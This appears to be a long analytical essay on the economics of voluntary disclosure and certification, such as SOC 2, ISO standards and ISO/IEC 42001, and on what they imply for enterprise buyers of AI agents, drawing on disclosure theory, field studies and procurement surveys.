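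Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. This requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The second condition often isn't met with AI vendors. When a vendor has no certificate, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor paid for a test and withheld the report.

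### What a review costs

If a review costs a vendor 10 per customer, there is a score *c* at which a vendor earns the same whether it discloses or stays silent. If it discloses, it keeps *c* − 10. If it stays silent, the hospital groups it with all vendors scoring between 0 and *c* and pays their average, *c*/2. The two amounts are equal when *c* is 20, so vendors scoring below 20 stay silent and sell for 10, and the rest pay for a review.

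As with the weak test in the worked example, the option of review leaves most of these vendors with less money. Each received 50 when nobody could disclose, and now only those scoring above 60 keep more than that. Vendors keep 42 on average, because 80% of them pay the 10 for review.

In this example, the cutoff is twice the cost until the cost reaches 50, when nobody discloses. A vendor can spread the cost of one review over all its customers, so the cutoff is lower for vendors with more customers. Suppose the review takes $50,000 in fees and staff time. For a startup with one customer, the cost is 50 per customer, so even an excellent startup doesn't disclose, and the hospital can infer nothing from the lack of a review. With ten customers the cutoff falls to 10, and with a hundred it falls to 1. Cost can therefore explain why a small new company has no review, but it is a poor excuse for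 a large vendor.

### Vendors that don't know how safe they are

Unraveling also assumes that vendors know their own quality. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts even when doing so would not affect the company's later earnings. According to the summary in *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022), Dye's explanation is that some sellers have no information to disclose. Buyers can't distinguish these sellers from those with bad news, so low-quality sellers can hide among them.

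If the review is still free but half of the vendors don't know their scores, the silent group contains the uninformed vendors, whose average score is 50, and the informed vendors whose scores are below the price of a silent product. That price is the average score of the whole silent group, which is about 41. Of every 100 vendors, 50 are uninformed, 21 are hiding a low score and 29 disclose. Even if only one vendor in ten were uninformed, a silent product would sell for 24, and informed vendors with scores below 24 would hide them.

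This explanation fits AI well, because a vendor that builds its agent on somebody else's model may know little about how that model fails, and test results are harder to interpret when models recognise tests. But vendors can choose to find out more. In the example with half of vendors uninformed, a vendor that takes a test and can hide a bad result expects to receive about 59, against 41 if it remains uninformed, so it would pay up to about 17 for the test. Vendors stay uninformed only if good tests cost more than that, or if knowing about a fault creates other problems, such as greater legal liability when the fault hurts somebody.

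Asseyer and Weksler find that certifiers can profit from this ambiguity. In their model, a single certifier sells reviews to sellers who don't know their own quality, and better products cost sellers more to supply. If every seller bought a review, buyers would treat an uncertified product as the worst on the market. If only some do, buyers can't tell whether an uncertified seller is hiding a result or never had one, so uncertified products sell for more than they would if every seller bought a review. A seller that gets a bad result can hide it and sell at that higher price, so sellers will pay more for a review. The certifier can then charge a high fee and leave part of the market unreviewed. Asseyer and Weksler add that a regulator who wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise certificate, because its fee would be lower and more sellers would buy it and disclose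 the result. AIUC, which wrote and runs its own standard, resembles this certifier more than a SOC 2 auditor does, because SOC 2 auditors have many competitors.

### Buyers who give silence the benefit of the doubt

Unraveling also fails if buyers don't treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. The experimenters also asked players what they believed about each other. Many receivers were too trusting when a sender disclosed nothing, at least without repeated feedback on their decisions. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were accurate on average.

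Trusting buyers can raise the cutoff below which vendors skip review by a lot. Suppose half of the hospitals assume a vendor with no review is average and pay 50, while the other half reason correctly. If the review is free, vendors below 33 skip it, whereas almost none would if every hospital reasoned correctly. If the review costs 10, the cutoff rises from 20 to 47, so nearly half of all vendors have no reason to seek one.

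Shoppers seem to make the same mistake with food. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that before a 1990 US law required nutrition labels, most low-fat salad dressings carried one and most of the fattier ones didn't. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) reports that sales of high-fat dressings fell substantially once labels became compulsory. Both findings come from a study by the economist Alan Mathios. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabelled dressings were very high in fat, the new labels should have changed their purchases much less. Careful shoppers could still account for some of the fall, because fat content varied widely among the unlabelled dressings and even a suspicious shopper could not have identified the fattiest.

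Purchasing departments are presumably warier than people buying salad dressing, and some demand a certificate before considering a bid. But because many leaks stay hidden, AI buyers rarely get the feedback that the experiment suggests people need.

### When disclosure starts a price war

Hotz and Xiao explain why good sellers may stay silent even when disclosure is free and buyers reason perfectly. Their model has two sellers at opposite ends of a line, with buyers spread between them. The farther a buyer is from a seller, the less that seller's product suits the buyer's tastes. Each product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers get an extra benefit from any product whose expected quality is above a threshold. For some mixtures of tastes, disclosure makes the two products closer substitutes, so buyers become more sensitive to price and both sellers earn less. Accurate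 certificates similarly reduced profits in Shapiro and Vu's experiment.

Hospitals might prefer different AI agents because each agent works best with a particular medical records system. While hospitals doubt the safety of both vendors' agents, each may consider only the one that suits its own system. Once both vendors prove their agents are safe, more hospitals will consider either, and the vendors must compete on price. A vendor that foresees this may prefer to go without a review whether or not its agent is safe, in which case hospitals can't infer anything about the agent's safety from the lack of a review.

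This could help explain why industries resist compulsory disclosure, which should not harm most sellers if they would disclose anyway. Hotz and Xiao mention that US car dealers lobbied successfully against inspection and disclosure rules for used cars in 1976, and that a restaurant association opposed compulsory hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998. The explanation is less persuasive for AI vendors' silence because it depends on a seller having few rivals. One vendor's silence does little to soften competition if a dozen others are showing hospitals their certificates.

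### Countersignalling

In all of these accounts, disclosing good news makes a seller look at least as good as staying silent. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that disclosure can make the seller look worse. Holding back evidence of quality to show that one doesn't need it is called countersignalling.

Their main example uses the same scale from 0 to 100, and a certificate shows only that a vendor scored at least 40. Buyers also hear about vendors from other people, and better vendors get more praise, so 70% of buyers have heard good things about a vendor with a score of 70. If no vendor shows its certificate, buyers who have heard good things about a vendor estimate its score at 67, and the others estimate 33. For the vendor with a score of 70, these estimates average about 57. If that vendor shows its certificate and buyers suspect that only a vendor that barely passed would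 show one, they estimate its score at 40, which is 17 points lower. Even a vendor with a score of exactly 40 would lose by showing its certificate, because buyers' estimates of its score average 47 if it stays silent.

Buyers have some reason for their suspicion, since vendors that barely pass gain the most from a certificate because they can rely least on other people's praise. In a second version of the example, where praise distinguishes more sharply among the best vendors, those with scores between 40 and 87 can show their certificates while those above 87 show none, like the vendors that failed. The market can also settle into full disclosure, depending on what buyers expect at the start.

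Harbaugh and To looked for this behaviour among economics professors in one US state. In departments that grant doctorates, which tend to be more prestigious, 6 of 128 professors used a title such as "Dr" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 in other departments. On course syllabi, 1 of 124 used a title, compared with 29 of 70 in other departments. Using a title is free, so cost can't explain the difference, though local custom could explain some of it.

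Countersignalling is easiest when the standard is low and buyers already think well of the seller. Many AI certificates report only a pass, and buyers already think well of a famous vendor. In the first example, raising the pass mark above 50 would make every vendor that passed disclose. Adding a second grade at 60 would do the same, because vendors below it would no longer benefit from being grouped with the best. A strong vendor would be less able to countersignal by withholding a review that reported how often an attack succeeded than one that reported only a pass. Harbaugh and To also suggest that a third party could publish the results, so that sellers benefit from good news without seeming too eager to share it.

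### Hygiene grades in Maricopa County

The best field evidence on countersignalling comes from restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary hygiene grades in October 2011. Inspectors arrive unannounced and, before they begin, ask the manager whether to post a grade from A to D on the county's website. The website lists any violations either way, so a determined diner can work out a missing grade. Theory predicts that nearly everyone will disclose under conditions close to these.

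Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants agreed to a posted grade in only 58% of inspections through March 2013. The rate was 66% for restaurants that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. A missing grade was therefore a weak sign of a worse result. The figures imply that about 70% of the restaurants that disclosed a grade received an A. About half of those that didn't disclose would have received one too, so a diner who took a missing grade to mean a dirty kitchen would have been wrong about half the time.

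Within the A grade, the pattern reversed. The cleanest A restaurants disclosed about 60% of the time and the others 67%. The gap narrowed to 5 percentage points when the researchers controlled for factors such as the restaurant's timing in the inspection cycle and whether it belonged to a chain, and it persisted when they added past violations and nearby competition. It was larger among restaurants with good Yelp reviews. Of the A restaurants that did not disclose, 46% were popular on Yelp, about twice the share among those that did. Countersignalling predicts this, since a restaurant with strong reviews has other evidence to rely on.

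But countersignalling explains only a small part of the silence in Maricopa County. A third of the less clean A restaurants and half of the B restaurants also declined to disclose, though the theory predicts that both groups would. Bederson and colleagues mention more ordinary possibilities, such as an absent owner or a manager who takes the default option of not participating. The study also didn't measure what diners concluded or spent, so it doesn't show that the best restaurants benefited from staying silent.

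### Whether a dominant AI vendor could skip review

A dominant vendor can spread the cost of a review over so many customers that it hardly matters. Market power doesn't excuse it from disclosing either, since even a monopolist has to disclose quality in Grossman's model. But buyers might still not assume the worst of such a vendor when it has no review, because they have other information about it. Thousands of companies use its products, security researchers attack them constantly, and a serious leak would probably make the news. If a hospital has heard of no such leak, that is some evidence that the products are secure, but it wouldn't be for a startup that nobody has tried to attack.

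A well-known vendor's reputation only partly protects it from suspicion when it has no review. Its fame reflects how useful its products are more than how safe they are, and customers may stay because switching is expensive. The vendor may also have avoided review for fear of a published failure. Even so, if its customers' purchasing rules don't require a certificate, a dominant vendor can probably skip one that most of its rivals could easily get without suffering much harm. It would be harder for the vendor to present skipping a demanding review with graded results as a sign of confidence.

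Some leading developers have released models before publishing safety reports. Developers write these reports themselves, though they often include results from outside testers. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the lack of one.

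Less than a week after Grok 4's launch, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had all published safety reports on leading models, received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. So xAI won at least one large contract despite having published no safety report for Grok 4. However, the department had probably chosen its suppliers before the launch, and it may have wanted several.

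There seems to be no documented case of an AI vendor losing sales because its safety report was late or missing, but there is also no convincing evidence that this has never happened. Buyers who ignore a late or missing safety report may still care about a missing SOC 2 report, because developers' safety reports deal largely with harm to third parties, which buyers have little reason to pay to prevent, while a SOC 2 report concerns the buyer's own data.

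Buyers notice a missing report more easily when the vendor has published them before. Google had published reports on earlier models, so its customers could see that one was missing, which comes close to Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect withholding. Michael Grubb's theory, which Bederson and colleagues discuss, implies that some good firms will never start disclosing because they fear having to continue. The restaurants showed no sign of this, and those that had already posted an A were more likely to disclose again. AI developers may have more reason for this fear, since they release new models every few months and cannot be sure that the next one will test as well as the last.

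## What SOC 2 and ISO certificates did for the companies that held them

SOC 2 and ISO certificates have existed long enough for researchers to see what happened to the companies that obtained them. A company may prosper after certification because the certificate won it customers, because preparing for the audit improved the way it works, or because it was already a better company before it applied. Buyers learn the most from a certificate in the last case, but a vendor can profit in all three.

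### Why one audit serves many customers

Capital One stores account balances on computers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The bank's accounts are only as reliable as those computers, so the bank and its auditor need evidence about AWS's controls. *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* (Schoenfeld, 2020) explains that letting every customer send in its own auditors would considerably disrupt AWS. Instead, AWS pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young for an audit meant for all its corporate customers. One of these audits covered 92 controls, including some over encrypted data transfers and software development.

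In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70, a standard for auditing payroll processors and other companies whose records feed into their clients' accounts. It dealt with financial reporting, but vendors began advertising their SAS 70 audits as proof of good security. The AICPA replaced it with SOC reports in 2011. SOC 1 covers financial reporting, SOC 2 covers security and related matters, and SOC 3 is a short version of SOC 2 that a company can publish.

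When customers share one audit, they don't each have to pay for the same work. No single customer has much reason to pay for an audit that all the others can read for free, so the vendor pays. Customers would save this money even if every vendor had an equally good report, so a SOC report can be worth buying without helping customers choose between vendors.

### What SOC audits cost and what the cost implies

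SOC reports are hard to study because US regulators don't collect them. In *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld gathered data by hand on the large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that about 29% had SOC audits. Companies that managed data for corporate customers were more likely to have one, which suggests that the kind of customer a company serves is a major factor in its decision to get audited.

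Companies with SOC audits paid their accountants about $900,000, or 70%, more a year in audit-related fees than otherwise similar companies without them. For comparison, the average company in the sample paid about $1.3 million a year for tax services. Alphabet spent $6.2 million on SOC audits in 2018. The data cover all SOC audits, including those concerned with financial reporting, so none of these figures is the price of a SOC 2 report. The companies are also very large, and a startup would pay far less.

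Schoenfeld uses the fees to estimate what the audits are worth. If managers rationally buy an audit only when they expect its benefits to exceed its cost, a company that pays $900,000 must expect to gain at least that much. The fee is therefore a lower bound, and the true benefit could be far larger. The argument is reasonable, though some of the $900,000 may pay for other services that the same companies tend to buy.

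The benefit of a SOC report to the vendor may have nothing to do with better security. Suppose a careful cloud provider and a careless one would each lose $5 million in profit without a SOC report to show customers. Both would pay $900,000 for one, and the fee would be equally good evidence that each values the report. This motive is realistic, since Schoenfeld notes that companies without a SOC audit may lose sales contracts. To learn whether the audits improve security, researchers would have to compare breaches or test results before and after a company's first audit. No study seems to have done this for SOC 2.

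A SOC audit does not guarantee against a breach, and the audit firm is typically not liable if one happens. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One's storage on AWS by exploiting a firewall that the bank had misconfigured. An accurate audit of AWS's controls could still have missed this, because the mistake was made by Capital One, a customer of AWS. An AI vendor's customers can make similar mistakes, such as giving an agent access to records it doesn't need.

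### ISO 9000 and profits

ISO 9000, the model for the later ISO standards, is a family of quality management standards under which a company defines and documents its procedures so that its output is consistent. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) studied manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Two years before they were certified, companies had operating income equal to 15.7% of their assets, compared with 12.7% for uncertified companies of similar size in the same industries.

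Anyone who compared certified and uncertified companies only after certification would credit the certificate with a difference in profitability that already existed. This error, called selection bias, affects every study of certificates that companies choose to seek. It makes the effects of certification harder for researchers to measure, but the pattern behind it could be useful to buyers, since the companies that held the certificate were more profitable. Their profitability doesn't show whether they also made better products.

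To deal with the bias, Corbett and colleagues paired each certified company with an uncertified one in the same industry that had similar assets and nearly the same return on assets two years before certification. Of the 1,103 companies in their data that gained a certificate between 1990 and 1997, 554 had suitable matches and enough financial information. By the third year after certification, the certified companies' return on assets had improved by 3.9 percentage points more than that of their matches, a difference equal to a quarter of the certified companies' starting level. Only 147 of the companies had data for that long, and the estimate ranges from 2.3 to 9 points depending on how the researchers chose the matches, but it is positive and statistically significant in every case.

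Most of the gain seems to have come from lower costs rather than new customers. As a share of sales, the cost of goods sold fell by 3.3 percentage points more at certified companies than at their matches. Sales also grew faster, by 3.7 points in the year of certification and 4.9 points in the following year, but the evidence for a lasting difference is weak. The timing suggests that preparing for certification also mattered, because more than half of the improvement in return on assets had appeared by the end of the year of certification, before customers had much time to respond.

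Matching on past profits doesn't remove every kind of selection. A new chief executive might tidy up the factory, cut waste and apply for ISO 9000 in the same year, and the company would outperform its match even if the certificate did nothing. Corbett and colleagues think such changes probably contributed. They suggest that certification prompts companies capable of good management to achieve it, and may not help the rest much. They also cite a study of companies in the Basque region of Spain, which found that more profitable companies were more likely to seek the certificate but did not become more profitable as a result.

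In a 2006 paper on ISO 9000, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King give customers a larger role. They followed American factories over 11 years and found that factories grew faster after certification, and that improvements in operations did not explain the growth. The effect was greater where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers in other ways, as one would expect of a signal, because a buyer who can easily inspect a factory has little use for a certificate. Corbett and colleagues describe the sales growth reported in an earlier version of Terlaak and King's paper as only partly consistent with signalling. ISO 9000 probably brought some companies extra business, but the evidence that certified companies cut their costs is firmer.

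### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001 applies the same approach to the environment. A holder must have environmental objectives, training and internal audits, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. It is especially useful for judging certificates because larger American factories have to report their toxic waste to the government, which lets researchers check holders' environmental performance instead of relying on their profits.

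*The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) studied 7,899 factories between 1995 and 2001, some of them certified to ISO's environmental standard. It compared each factory's waste, weighted by toxicity, with the amount predicted by its size and industry. Certified factories performed 0.18 standard deviations worse than their peers. If performance follows a bell curve, this puts the typical certified factory at about the 43rd percentile. The difference is small, but in the wrong direction for a signal of clean production. Some members of the committee behind the standard had told the US Congress that it would pick out the companies most committed to the environment.

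Certification didn't make these factories dirty; those with worse records were more likely to seek it, a pattern called adverse selection. They may have done so because they had more need to show customers they were trying to improve.

Certified factories were still more likely than others to have a working environmental management system, and factories with such a system improved more in the following year, by about 0.08 standard deviations. To keep selection bias out of this result, King and colleagues compared each factory with its own past, which removed any permanent differences between factories. The estimated effect of certification itself was 0.06 standard deviations, but it did not meet their strict test for statistical significance. They caution that most factories had held the certificate too briefly for its effects to show.

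A certificate like this suggests that a supplier is improving but that its current performance is weak. Suppose 8% of test attacks succeed against a certified vendor's agent and the vendor cuts that rate by a quarter each year, while the rate for an uncertified rival's agent stays at 5%. The certified vendor will be the better choice in two years, when its rate reaches 4.5%, but a hospital signing a one-year contract today should prefer the rival.

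King and colleagues conclude that the more useful a standard's practices are, the less likely certification is to identify the best companies. Suppose certification costs any vendor 20. Adopting the required practices saves a weak vendor 25, because it had none of them, but saves a strong vendor only 5. If customers pay 10 more for a certified product, the weak vendor gains 15 by getting certified and the strong one loses 5. Any premium large enough to attract the strong vendor, such as 30, also attracts the weak one. The standard may still do a lot of good by getting the weak vendor to adopt practices it lacked.

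The study also found that factories were more likely to certify when their potential buyers were farther away, and found some evidence that factories in industries that export more were also more likely to certify. After Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced that they would favour certified suppliers, suppliers to car makers were much more likely to certify than others, although they had been no more likely to have an environmental management system beforehand. The car makers favoured certified suppliers because they could not easily see what went on inside a supplier's factory.

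### ISO 27001 and share prices

Researchers have mostly judged ISO 27001, the information security standard, by how investors react when a company is certified. In an event study, they use the whole market's movement to estimate how the company's shares would have moved that day without the news. They treat the difference between the actual and estimated movement, called the abnormal return, as the response to the news. This avoids one form of selection bias, because a well-run company's share price already reflects its good management before certification. But the method works only for listed companies whose certification dates researchers can find.

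*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) covers 111 announcements by companies on American exchanges. Shares rose an average of 0.72% more than expected over the day of the announcement and the day before. The gain was 1.02% for announcements from 2013 onwards, a period that began with several very large data breaches. For earlier announcements it was 0.45%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

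*The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found the opposite for 76 certifications around the world. The average abnormal return was as low as −1.17% over six days, and about 70% of the returns were negative. The paper also found that shares rose by up to 1.06% after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that requires basic protections such as firewalls and prompt software updates. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System Standards* (Shoraka, 2011), a doctoral thesis at Nova Southeastern University, found no reaction to ISO certification.

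| Study | Certificate | Sample | What counts as the event | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and colleagues | ISO 27001 | 111 announcements in the US, 2005–2015 | Public announcement | +0.72% over two days |
| Malliouris and Simpson | ISO 27001 | 76 certifications, mostly 2016–2018, most often in Australia and Japan | Date of the certificate | As low as −1.17% over six days |
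| Malliouris and Simpson | Cyber Essentials | 145 certifications of large British companies, 2014–2018 | Date of the certificate | Up to +1.06% over six days |
| Shoraka | ISO information security standard | 32 US companies in a related paper | Public announcement | No reaction |

Some studies may have found no benefit because their samples were small. A paper by Shoraka and Gurvirender Tejay covered only 32 companies, according to the literature review in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026). If a typical share moves by 2% a day for reasons specific to the company, chance alone will often shift the average of 32 two-day returns by half a percentage point. A study of that size could easily miss a gain of 0.72%. The same goes for a 2016 study by Hsu and colleagues, which found no benefit among 25 companies.

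The two larger studies found opposite effects, and small samples don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the studies looked for certificates in different places. Deane and colleagues searched mainly for press releases and news stories, and companies probably publicise a certificate when they expect investors or customers to care. Malliouris and Simpson used an official directory, which also includes companies that didn't publicise their certificates. In their sample, 58 of the 76 certificates belonged to subsidiaries rather than to the listed company. They suggest that investors outside the US may react differently, or may have been unpleasantly surprised to learn that a company had not already made the investment.

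Both effects also look too large to come from certification alone. The median company in the American sample was worth $6.9 billion, so a gain of 0.72% comes to about $49 million, while a certificate costs $100,000 on average and somewhat more at a big company. Investors may see the certificate as a sign of much wider spending on security, which would justify a larger reaction. But that doesn't readily explain why a parent company should lose more than 1% of its value because a subsidiary passed an audit. Other news in the same week, or chance, seems at least as likely an explanation. These results are too inconsistent to show that ISO 27001 either raises or lowers a company's value.

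Cyber Essentials is linked more directly to revenue, because a company cannot bid for some British government contracts without it. Malliouris and Simpson give the example of G4S, a security company that depends heavily on public contracts and whose shares rose by an average of 2.08% around its certifications. Even so, the evidence for Cyber Essentials is mixed. Only 54.5% of the awards came with a positive return, about what chance would give, and the average return falls from 1.06% to 0.30% once they limit the influence of extreme cases.

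Share prices are also an indirect measure of security. Shoraka got slightly closer to measuring it by comparing how investors reacted to data breaches at certified and uncertified companies, and found no difference. If investors had believed that certified companies had better defences, they might have treated a breach at one of them as bad luck, but apparently they did not.

Accounting results are more favourable to ISO 27001. According to Özmen and colleagues, a 2022 study by Podrecca and colleagues linked the certificate to higher profitability, labour productivity and sales at 143 US-listed companies. Sales improved particularly at companies that operated internationally. Studies of ISO 9000 similarly found that holders became more efficient and that the certificate seemed to help most with buyers who could not easily check for themselves.

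### From distinguishing mark to entry requirement

A certificate can stop helping buyers tell vendors apart while becoming harder for vendors to do without. In the earlier worked example, 40% of vendors are safe, and buyers pay $100,000 a year for a safe agent and $40,000 for an unsafe one. Suppose that half of the safe vendors and a tenth of the unsafe ones hold a certificate at first, and that almost all vendors hold one later.

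| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Safe vendors with a certificate | 50% | 95% |
| Unsafe vendors with a certificate | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that a certified vendor is safe | 77% | 44% |
| Chance that an uncertified vendor is safe | 27% | 14% |
| Price with a certificate | $86,200 | $66,500 |
| Price without a certificate | $56,200 | $48,600 |

A buyer who knew nothing about a vendor would pay $64,000. In the early market, a certificate adds about $22,000 to that price, and not having one lowers it by about $8,000. In the late market, a certificate adds only $2,500, but not having one lowers the price by more than $15,000. The certificate has become an entry requirement, so a vendor needs it to be considered but gains no advantage over others who hold it. Vendors will still pay well for it, which is another reason the fees in Schoenfeld's data cannot show whether SOC audits distinguish good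 companies from bad ones.

In practice the penalty for lacking a certificate can be harsher, because a purchasing department with 50 bids to read may reject all the uncertified vendors. This saves time, and a manager can more easily defend choosing a certified vendor if something goes wrong.

ISO 9000 certification seems to have changed from an advantage into a basic requirement. The first certificate in Corbett and colleagues' data dates from 1990. By 1997 there were more than 21,000 in the US, and in the early 2000s over 38,000 American facilities and 560,000 worldwide were certified, according to the ISO Survey, ISO's regular count of certificates. Corbett and colleagues found that in many cases the profits of certified companies had barely improved, while those of similar companies without a certificate had declined substantially. They describe ISO 9000 as a "qualifying" criterion rather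 than an "order-winning" one, and point out that a company can hardly gain a lasting advantage from a standard open to everybody. They are cautious about this reading because so many companies dropped out of the data in later years.

ISO 27001 has spread less widely than ISO 9000. The ISO Survey counted 39,501 organisations certified to ISO 27001 in 2017, about a fourteenth of the number of facilities that held ISO 9000 in the early 2000s. Of the 97 Finnish technology companies that Özmen and colleagues examined, 35 were certified. So the certificate could still distinguish vendors in some markets, even if customers in others already insist on it. The share-price results don't show how much of its value the certificate has lost. Investors' reaction in the American study grew over time, whereas it should have shrunk if the certificate were losing value, but rising demand for security may explain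 the growth.

Governments, like customers, can turn certificates into requirements. Britain did so directly with Cyber Essentials, but governments can also do it indirectly. Özmen and colleagues describe how European cybersecurity rules make organisations in critical sectors manage the risks in their networks, and how ISO 27001 helps companies comply with such laws. A hospital that has to answer to a regulator for its suppliers' security will probably ask them for a document it can keep on file.

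An entry requirement can still protect buyers if meeting it takes real work. Requiring every supplier to have firewalls and install software updates promptly makes the worst suppliers improve or shuts them out, though it doesn't help buyers choose among the rest. If suppliers can meet the requirement with paperwork alone, it neither protects buyers nor helps them choose.

### Lessons for AI certificates

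ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, like the three ISO standards in these studies, so their record is probably the best available guide to it. A buyer can expect a certificate holder to have a working system for managing AI, and has some reason to expect improvement. But the certificate doesn't show that the holder is already safer than a vendor without one, because a vendor whose agent recently leaked a customer's records may well be more eager to get certified than a vendor that has had no such incident.

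The studies are a weaker guide to AIUC-1, because AIUC-1 includes testing the product itself with attacks. ISO 14001 might have attracted cleaner factories if it had limited toxic waste, since dirty factories would then have had to spend more to qualify. Similarly, a certificate that requires an agent to resist most attacks should cost a careless vendor more than a careful one.

AI certificates may also become entry requirements faster than ISO 9000 did. ISO 9000 was the first standard of its type, so many companies had to build a quality system from nothing. An AI vendor with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate can reuse much of the documentation and many of the procedures, and its customers are used to asking for such reports and certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could therefore make a vendor stand out for only a fairly short time.

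Certified and uncertified factories had to report their waste in the same way, and without those reports researchers could not have discovered that ISO 14001 holders polluted more than their peers. There is no comparable public record of AI vendors' leaks, wrong refunds and successful attacks. If the vendors with the worst records were the most eager for an AI certificate, buyers would struggle to find out.

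## What enterprise buyers say they want and what they act on

AI certificates will become entry requirements only if customers insist on them, and the companies that sell certification say customers already do. The evidence comes from surveys of what buyers say they want, questionnaires and contracts that record what they require, and their purchases. Surveys are the weakest evidence, because a manager can tell a pollster that AI safety matters without giving anything up. Written requirements are stronger, because they may rule out the vendor with the best product, but the buyer can waive them. Purchases are the strongest, because they show what buyers will spend money or give up a favourite supplier to get.

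### Surveys and the 83% figure

Singh's *The Certificate You Did Not List* (2026), an essay by the founder of an AI advisory firm, says that 83% of procurement teams at Fortune 500 companies plan to require "alignment" with ISO/IEC 42001 from technology vendors by 2027. The essay credits "a 2026 Gartner survey" but gives no title, sample or question. Gartner (2026) did survey 101 chief procurement officers in January and February, but its headline result was that 36% felt very confident they could redesign their departments' roles and processes around AI. No Gartner publication with the 83% figure has been found, and it is best to disregard the number until one is.

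Even if the 83% figure is genuine, it only measures what respondents planned to do. Singh adds that alignment doesn't always mean a certificate, since documents that match the standard's controls may be enough. The figure is also hard to reconcile with how few certificates exist. It implies that about 415 of America's biggest companies will have the requirement by 2027, but Singh estimates that a little over 350 organisations worldwide held a certificate in April 2026. If those buyers insisted on a certificate, they would have to turn away most of their AI vendors.

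A second figure comes from A-LIGN, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 services. Orloff's *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* cites A-LIGN's 2026 benchmark report, in which four out of five organisations said that customers ask them directly how they manage AI risk. This figure measures how many vendors are asked, and it could be this high even if few buyers ask. If each customer has a 5% chance of asking, a vendor with 32 customers has about an 81% chance of being asked at least once. The figure also doesn't show what customers did with the answers.

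Forecasts can also look like survey results. The research firm IDC predicted that by 2027 half of the IT buyers in Asia and the Pacific will work only with vendors that meet social, environmental and governance criteria for responsible AI, according to a BizTechReports article. IDC could make this prediction without any buyer having said so, and the criteria are much broader than safety.

Surveys from organisations with less to gain from certification have tended to lead with other subjects. In May and June 2025, Gartner surveyed 2,501 chief information officers and other technology executives. One in three chief information officers outside the US wanted to pay more attention to a vendor's region, compared with 16% of those in the US. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled professionals who audit and secure company systems, the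 people most likely to read a SOC 2 report. It led with their own employers' use of AI. 90% believed employees were using it, and 22% said its return had met or exceeded expectations. Neither result shows that buyers are indifferent to outside review, but executives choosing a vendor have many other concerns, and a survey limited to certificates cannot show how certificates rank among them.

### What buyers put in writing

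*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification of AI but treats buyers' indifference as perhaps the most practical objection. The paper concedes that a signal outside buyers' gatekeeping systems remains "informationally interesting but commercially weak". This implies that certification helps a vendor more when buyers ask about it in purchasing questionnaires than when they only approve of it in general.

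According to Singh, large companies' purchasing teams now ask about ISO/IEC 42001 in the questionnaires they send to vendors. Microsoft has written the standard into its assurance programme for some suppliers of AI systems. Public buyers don't always do the same. Under an April 2025 White House budget office memo on buying AI, federal agencies must stop vendors from training publicly available models on non-public agency data without consent, but they don't have to require an ISO certificate.

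Asking vendors about a certificate is a much weaker requirement than excluding those without one. Singh describes a vendor with a current SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate and penetration test results, whose contract renewal stalls because it left the line for ISO 42001 blank. ISMS.online's *Does ISO 42001 Now Determine Who Wins or Loses in Procurement?* goes further, describing vendors that lose bids over a missing signature. Singh and ISMS.online both have something to sell to worried vendors, and neither names the buyer, so nobody can check whether anything else was wrong with the bid.

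Other accounts from the same industry are less dramatic. Orloff, who expects the certificate to become standard within two years, says that some vendors now tell prospects it is "on our roadmap", and that prospects accept this. Orloff would stop accepting that answer from a vendor that gave it two years in a row without much progress. State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*, a compilation of data and advice, estimates that the smallest programme that will satisfy a large customer costs $30,000 to $50,000 and takes 90 days. This covers five documents, a quarterly review and evidence to back up the answers to a 20-question assessment. A certificate would cost another $30,000 to $80,000, and State of AI says that vendors can pass without one. HFS Research, which advises companies on technology services, recommends that buyers make the certificate mandatory, which suggests that most have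 not yet done so.

Together, these accounts suggest that in 2026 many large buyers ask about ISO/IEC 42001, but fewer insist on it. A requirement that vendors can meet with a promise doesn't distinguish careful vendors from careless ones, because both can make the promise. The requirement may still have an effect a year later, when the buyer asks whether the vendor kept its promise.

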